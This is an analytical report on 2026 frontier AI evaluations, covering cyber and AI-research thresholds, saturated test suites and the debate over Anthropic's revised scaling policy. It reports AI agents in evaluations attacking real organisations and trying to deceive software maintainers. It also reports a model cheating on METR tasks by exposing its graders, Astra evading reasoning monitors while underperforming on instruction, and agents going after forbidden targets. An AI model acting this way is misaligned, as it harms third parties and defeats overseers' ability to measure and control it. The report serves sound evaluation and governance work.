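Two checks had appeared to support the February estimate. Leaving out any single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI's analysis of METR's software-task data, done in the same way, gave 4.2 months. But leaving out one model at a time shows only how much the estimate depends on the models already in it, not how far the next model might depart from the trend. Planners should therefore allow for a larger error than such checks suggest.

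Part of the difficulty was a shortage of long tasks. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time after AISI removed the token limit. AISI therefore could not put a firm upper limit on what either model could do. Experts had also timed only just over a third of the tasks, so AISI relied on estimates for the rest.

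Adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months. The sudden improvement may therefore have been larger in cyber attack than in software work generally, or AISI's small number of long tasks may have exaggerated it.

The token limit makes models look weaker, but AISI keeps it because models succeed so often without it that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

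### OpenAI's threshold, from High to Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two cyber thresholds that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of them, High, if it can write working remote attacks on well-defended systems using zero-days, which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. It also reaches High if it can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy break-ins at companies or industrial sites.

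A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cyber capability but expected its models to cross it soon. The model had scored 76 percent on capture-the-flag challenges, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5 in August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High, so it started work on safeguards before it needed them.

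The first model OpenAI treated as High was GPT-5.3-Codex, in February 2026. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but its tests could not rule it out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more definite, writing on X that the model "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

In Irregular's independent tests, the model had done well on narrow tasks but completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* describes the High label as a cautious stance that early-warning thresholds can trigger. The label is therefore compatible with Irregular's results, but it didn't show what the model could do by itself.

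OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests. It also added automated monitors that sent suspicious traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. OpenAI expected the rerouting to affect very little traffic, so the precaution would cause little disruption even if it turned out to be unnecessary.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had Critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal tests and expert judgement. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

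OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but mainly because of the Hugging Face incident in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. On 18 August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

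OpenAI had published its framework in December 2023, long before a model approached the Critical level, but when the warning came it had not finished building the secure research environment required for a Critical model. It deserves credit for acting before it had proof, but it might have avoided some of these delays if it had built those safeguards while its models were still at High.

On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The test could not measure ability beyond that score, and OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two zero-days, which are previously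 unknown flaws.

The most relevant evidence came from tests in which experts directed Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. This is close to what the threshold describes, although the threshold refers to "many" systems and OpenAI described attacks on two. OpenAI gave no passing score in either announcement, so the final decision seems to have depended on judgement.

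Relying on judgement is acceptable when it leads to stronger safeguards. It will be harder to accept if OpenAI later argues that a similar model falls below Critical, because outsiders will have no agreed score for checking that claim.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical. It initially limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters apply if the model doesn't refuse, but the claim that these safeguards are sufficient is OpenAI's own.

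OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on an evaluation without being noticed, the model could avoid detection by monitors that read its reasoning. This does not show that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it means that testers of later models can rely less on a common check for low scores, which is to read the model's reasoning to see whether it was trying.

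### When evaluations reached real systems

Evaluators have to build a safe place to run cyber tests before models are strong enough to cause damage outside them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a cyber evaluation. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported on 4 August that two independent testers had found more cases.

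AISI had been comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using 122 runs across seven models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 occasions, spread over ten runs, on which agents acted against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. One of the maintainers recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

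Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. These actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5, 1 of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. These numbers are a poor guide to how often the models would behave this way elsewhere. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because some later agents found and used what earlier ones had left online.

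The agents had not broken out of AISI's secure environment. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. It had judged the risk of this setup acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

In March, AISI had published a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape from a secure environment. A week before the incident, it reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. But a benchmark for escapes could not have revealed this problem, because the agents used access that AISI had allowed.

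The instructions did not stop agents from crossing the boundary either. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the simulated networks agents could attack and listed several systems as off limits. They did not specifically forbid agents from using the internet to act against other people's systems, or from deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents crossed the boundary in other runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

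Evaluators need realistic tools and no filters for good elicitation, but they also need restrictions to keep testing safe. AISI plans to control internet access in finer detail, justify it for each test instead of allowing it by default, and monitor agents as they work. In July, the unsanctioned activity began three days before the alert, though AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Evaluators could also copy the tools a model is likely to need into the simulated network in advance, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic.

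Safe testing also requires extra computing power. OpenAI now requires its monitoring system for training and evaluation runs in which its strongest models use tools. The company estimates that the system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

The incidents also interrupted testing. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. OpenAI halted research runs in which models could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

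These halts were sensible, but they came just as models were approaching the highest thresholds. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 30 percent during six weeks without tests. A developer that continues training during such a halt can cross a threshold without anyone measuring it. It should either slow its training as well or leave a larger safety buffer. The time it allows for preparing a test should also include building a secure test environment.

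OpenAI tried to make its next model, Astra, less likely to behave this way. It tested the models on the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, adding tempting targets that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. On 28 September, however, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

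Both results can be correct because the simulations differ. OpenAI had modelled its test on a known incident, and on 9 September it added a caution to the system card, saying that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. AISI's result supports that caution. Evaluators should assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, and build an environment that would contain it if it did. On 1 October AISI described the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained.

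## How tests of autonomy and automated AI research fared

A model that can do AI research could help its developer build a stronger model sooner, which would leave less time to prepare for every other threshold. METR and the developers tried to detect this ability early by giving models long technical tasks to complete alone. By early 2026, most of those tasks were too easy for the strongest models, and Anthropic now asks whether AI has sped up its own progress.

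### How METR's task suite works

METR's suite consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each task is a single piece of work that is hard to split up. Debugging a complex system qualifies, because each repair reveals new problems. But METR would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt can't distort much. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies on experts' estimates or on its own quality checks.

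These lengths could be too short or too long. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But METR's workers are new to each project, like freelancers or recent hires, and someone who already knew the code would finish sooner.

METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose suitable agent software, and runs the model six times on each of the other tasks. After checking for cheating and for runs that needed more tokens, it fits a curve of success against task length. The model's time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%, though its success rate on individual tasks of that length can be far from 50%. On an earlier version of the suite, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time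 on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To locate that crossing, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. When a model completes almost every task, the results don't determine the upper end of the curve.

### How the suite ran out

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed its estimates, and the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central figure to 2.3 times. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks, and only five tasks in the suite lasted 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

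In March, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Sixteen hours is four doublings above the one-hour time horizon of the leading model in February 2025. At METR's published rate of one doubling every seven months, the test suite would have stayed usable until mid-2027, but a model reached its limit after 13 months.

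OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the next model METR reported on, was even harder to measure because its time horizon depended on how METR scored runs in which it cheated. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

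| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A run where the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability and counting it as a success may overstate it. Excluding such runs avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months.

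METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores shared by OpenAI suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement was reasonable, but it no longer depended on METR's own test. METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, though it said the review did not change its conclusions.

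On 20 November, six months after the notice about unreliable measurements, METR published replacement results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). A time horizon that doubles every four months would grow 2.8 times in those six months. One open-ended task asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR therefore has tasks that current models fail, but some need human judges, which makes them slower to run.

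METR does not appear to have published the cost of building a long task. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. The cost of timing people on long tasks may partly explain why. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has assumed elsewhere, one attempt costs $2,400 for a 16-hour task and about $25,000 for a month-long task, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as 167 working hours. Three attempts at each of 30 month-long tasks would cost about $2.25 million, not counting the cost of designing and checking the tasks.

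METR has also tried a measure with no top score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that each further 1 percent reduction took about $2,500 worth of their work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run and calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person would achieve the same improvement and below which the model would achieve more.

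The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5 percent. METR stressed that the human cost was very uncertain, and the contest covers one narrow problem. But a stronger model would get a higher estimate, so METR could use the measure for longer than a test with a fixed set of tasks.

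### From task scores to the pace of progress

Anthropic made a similar change. By 2025, it had replaced its 2023 task score with two thresholds: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and dramatically accelerating AI progress. Tasks of two to eight hours served only as a checkpoint. In 2026, Anthropic instead asked whether AI had caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace.

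By then the task tests could rule out very little. Anthropic had disclosed in a system card that all its AI research evaluations were close to saturation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a public example, CORE-Bench, in which a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models scored about 20 percent in 2024 and saturated the test 15 months later. Anthropic argued that only evidence from inside the companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up AI development.

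Some of that evidence came from asking staff. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and their median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. By October, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

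METR gave these polls little weight. METR (2026) criticised an earlier staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing when it reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report. It also had reason to doubt such answers in general, because experienced programmers in its 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the October answers very weak evidence, partly because staff had put little effort into them.

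Even an accurate answer would not show how much faster the whole company works. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, modelled how work other than coding limits the benefit of faster coding. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes 12 times as fast, and the other work gets no faster, the researcher works only 1.85 times as fast overall. Anthropic's staff were estimating their whole productivity, so the example doesn't correct their figure, but it shows how a large gain on some tasks can become a modest one for the company.

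METR found that the February report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion about risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. A test of whether a model can replace a researcher can't rule this out, because a model that fails might still make every researcher twice as productive.

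### Whether Anthropic's progress has doubled

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Still, the company had not found a sustained doubling of its pace.

Those findings are compatible. If the 26 percent had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, Anthropic would have worked about 1.35 times as fast. For Anthropic to work twice as fast, AI would also have had to speed up much of the work that people led.

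METR investigated from August to October, with access to unreleased models, internal data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured the roughly twofold acceleration relative to the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed roughly 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but this estimate was very uncertain.

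This puts Anthropic close to its threshold but doesn't settle whether it has crossed it. The benchmark index showed an acceleration of 1.9 times. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would account for an acceleration of about 1.7 times. Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold depends on whether the policy counts only the acceleration that AI caused, and on how long a doubling must last to be "sustained".

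METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already passed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that from her reading of the report and the policy, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted by thezvi). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

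A rate of progress has no maximum, so in principle this kind of measure can't saturate. But Anthropic's index combines benchmark scores, so it will keep working only if someone supplies new benchmarks that the best models don't already pass. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 20 percent higher than Anthropic's earlier pace, a 1.9-fold acceleration becomes 1.6-fold.

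The measure also gives no lead time. The faster growth began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Some delay is unavoidable, because a change has to last a while before anyone can call it sustained. Meanwhile, the developer is already using the models that cause the acceleration, and they may be helping to build their successors. A developer that waits for a confirmed doubling before starting on safeguards will also have less time to finish them, because its models are improving twice as fast.

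Outsiders would have noticed the acceleration even later. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump with Mythos. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Only Anthropic can supply those models' scores, and it chooses what to publish. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He may be right about the risk, but readers cannot check much of METR's result for themselves.

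### OpenAI's research intern

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. The research-scientist condition concerns ability rather than outcome, so it can give a warning before the acceleration happens, provided that someone has a test for it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High.

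In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI used the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

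This help doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, because interns work under direction. But it makes the success rate a poor measure of autonomy. If agents succeed at 80 tasks out of 100 and people step in on 45 of those 80, the agents completed only 35 alone. The figures also can't be compared directly with METR's time horizons, since METR's agents work without help. OpenAI measured its own system and chose the definition, but it also reported the interventions, so readers can judge how much the agents still depended on people.

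### Two papers that the original authors rejected

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, an independent group (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. The group gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike any it has seen before. The agents could not find the answers online, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would a conference submission.

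Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further credit for experiments. The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help, although the researchers had to fix one bug in the agent software. Of the 11 collaborators who predicted beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors, nine wrongly expected that they would.

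The failures came from poor research judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals that might reveal unfamiliar data and, when those failed, concluded that no signal of that kind would work. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

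More feedback didn't solve this. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which raised many of the same faults as the human experts and never recommended acceptance over 15 rounds of revision. The agents needed to rethink their experiments, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the AI reviewer recognised good research, because it had no accepted papers to judge.

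Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, so the first agent program is less likely to have been to blame. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the submissions and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues released most of their material so that other experts could check the verdicts. They found no significant cheating, but an agent has less opportunity to cheat when there is no scoring program to exploit.

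Anthropic's internal results suggest that its models' research judgement is improving. According to gentic.news, when models and researchers each proposed the next step in a research session, the best model's proposal was better than the researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. These results don't contradict the two rejections, because choosing the next step is easier than choosing a worthwhile question or recognising that a whole approach has failed.

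The case studies are good evidence that the agents tested could not do this kind of research alone, but they can't rule out that the agents had reached Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic's researchers told METR that people still led most of the work and used AI mainly as an assistant. A model that does the engineering well can speed up such a team even if its own papers would be rejected. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined score, which agents already do well.

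## What to do when a test is missing, outgrown or unclear

A developer that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold still has to decide whether to release it and with what safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI both faced this decision over biology in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI faced it over cyberattacks and Anthropic faced it over automated research.

### Four choices and what they cost

The developer can use a precautionary trigger, applying the threshold's safeguards because it can't rule out the capability. It can keep its existing protections while it builds a harder test. It can argue that its safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model has the capability. Or it can stop training or deploying the model until a test exists.

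| Choice | If the model is harmless | If the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the safeguards now | The developer pays for protection it didn't need, and filters block some legitimate work | Protection is in place, though it may be too weak |
| Build a harder test and wait | The developer loses little beyond the cost of the test | People use a poorly protected model until the test is finished |
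| Argue from safeguards | The developer pays for the safeguards and for evidence that they work | The safeguards prevent harm if the argument is right, and give false confidence if it is wrong |
| Stop until a test exists | The developer loses income and falls behind its rivals, and users lose a useful model | This model does no harm, but a rival may release a similar one |

A rough calculation shows why the same uncertain evidence can justify one choice and not another. A precaution is worth taking if:

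> *p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *L* is the damage it would then cause each year, *r* is the share of that damage the precaution would prevent, and *C* is the yearly cost of the precaution.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage a year, and that safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent 80 percent of that damage. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 0.6 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, leaving them off for six months while researchers build a better test saves $25 million but adds $400 million in expected damage. The developer should therefore turn the safeguards on before building the test.

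Now suppose no available safeguard works and the only protection is a pause that costs $5 billion a year. With the same $10 billion of damage, the pause is worth it only if the chance of danger is above 50 percent. If the damage would be $100 billion, the threshold falls to 5 percent. But if rivals will soon offer a similar model and the pause prevents only a fifth of that $100 billion, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

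These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out a conflict of interest. The developer pays for the precaution, but other people suffer most of the damage, so a company that counts only its own losses will act too late. People who fear human extinction would also object to putting a price on the damage.

Anthropic and OpenAI both applied biology safeguards as a precaution in 2025, and such safeguards can stay in place for a long time. Nine months after Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high or that it was low. A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution should therefore plan to pay for them indefinitely.

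### Anthropic's zone of ambiguity

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

In the announcement, Anthropic explained that when a model crossed one of its pre-set thresholds, the company had expected to apply the safeguards itself and use its evidence to help persuade governments and rivals to do the same. But it wrote that the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

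Biology was Anthropic's main example. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic had applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

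Anthropic said it also rewrote the policy because the United States government had come to put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety, and because one company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher thresholds. RAND, an American research institute, had described its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

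The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and grades its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains a promise to delay development in two situations, but both concern only models that meet its threshold for automated research:

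- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

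Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but has not committed to doing so. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals' models pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the Risk Report.

Some of the ambiguity came from the thresholds themselves. Anthropic worded its threshold for automated research three different ways within five months. In February, a model would meet the threshold if it compressed two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how much researchers produce. In July, it added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had "proven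 difficult to operationalize".

The July wording resolves part of the question that METR's investigation left open. AI does not have to cause all of a doubling in Anthropic's pace; it is enough that automation could plausibly have caused a substantial part. But Anthropic still decides what counts as plausible and substantial. Each revision is defensible, but a team that had built a test around the February wording might have been measuring the wrong thing by July.

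### Karnofsky's argument for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. He gave his own reasons, which go further than the company's, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026).

Karnofsky thinks the original idea relied on a single moment of danger that had to come early enough for companies to prevent serious harm, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. He now expects a "grey zone" between when a developer can no longer show that its model is safe and when it can convince others that the model is dangerous. He thinks developers may spend a long time there. If Anthropic paused alone during that time, he expects most people would think it was raising a false alarm, and some rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity.

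He also said that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of its highest thresholds for weapons or research, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down. This could have badly damaged the company with, in his view, little benefit to the public. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions.

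This evidence comes from someone who worked on the policy every day, and it was awkward for his employer. It also fits how the thresholds worked, because the developer ran the tests, interpreted them, and would have faced the consequences of an unwelcome result.

Karnofsky believes the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. Under it, Anthropic made its models much harder to jailbreak for help with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers had to build filters, engineers had to run them cheaply in live products, and other staff had to handle complaints, exemptions and companies that resold the models. Karnofsky doubts that so many teams would have cooperated without a public goal that the company's leaders supported.

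Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next, higher thresholds within two years. The old policy seemed to require protecting the models' weights from government-backed hackers by then. Karnofsky saw no way to do that without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could either attempt projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope that models would not reach the thresholds soon.

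He also denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main aim of these policies. METR's 2023 proposal suggested an exception for a company whose rivals refused to slow down. The company could continue if it had exhausted the alternatives and openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's first policy had a similar exception for an "extreme emergency", and that its second widened the exception.

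Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, compared three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to prefer the third option. They still feared that other companies would weaken their promises without becoming more open.

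### The case against dropping it

Much of the press coverage described the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) cited a *Wall Street Journal* headline saying that Anthropic had dialled back its safety commitments. He thought the headline left out a lot but wasn't wrong.

A commenter called aysja made the strongest objection under Karnofsky's post. Aysja argued that if fear of a pause pushes a company to understate the danger, this is a reason to doubt the company can govern itself. Anthropic removed that pressure by removing the pause, which, on aysja's argument, leaves it free to release a dangerous model. Aysja also argued that if nobody can measure the danger well, no company knows whether its models are safe, and that Anthropic should have responded with more caution instead of giving up its red lines.

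One view is that ambiguity should count against the developer. A commenter under Mowshowitz's article argued that critics had no duty to propose better thresholds. In the commenter's view, the people building a potentially world-ending technology have to explain why it won't kill everyone, and they shouldn't build it if they can't.

Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would invest too little in precautions once it no longer had to stop if they were missing. The same concern applies to tests. Under the policies of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough below the thresholds. Without a good test, it would have struggled to make that case and might have had to pause. Now it may only have to admit the gap in a Risk Report. That gives a company with many urgent projects less reason to spend months on a test for a capability that no model has yet.

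But the old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid a sensitive test. At the highest thresholds, a test that detected the capability could have stopped the company's work, while one that missed it would have let the work continue. The threat of a pause encourages a developer to have a test ready, but it doesn't ensure that the test is good. Someone who doesn't stand to lose from the result needs to check the test.

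Other critics objected that Anthropic had broken its word. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He cited a comment in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, wrote that the conditions under which Anthropic "commits to pausing" were "very clear".

Hubinger replied that he had been describing the policy as it stood, not promising that it would never change. Habryka answered that a company has not committed to something if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic's policies had always allowed revisions, but people may reasonably have expected changes to the details and not to the central promise. According to aysja, some people had made career decisions because of that promise.

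Habryka concluded more broadly that "If-then commitments are dead." He thought that much of the AI safety field had spent years building tests for conditional promises that no company would keep, and that it should have argued for measures that take effect at once, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI or limits on building data centres. Someone from METR replied that its tests are meant to stop the world from being taken by surprise, and that this is useful whether or not companies keep their promises. Karnofsky added that he had seen even less political support for slowing AI immediately.

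Karnofsky also replied to aysja that people in any organisation feel pressure to avoid admitting mistakes, so this pressure doesn't prove that an organisation is badly governed. He disagreed that stricter promises are always safer, because a company that has promised the wrong thing must keep that promise using time and money that could have reduced the risk in other ways.

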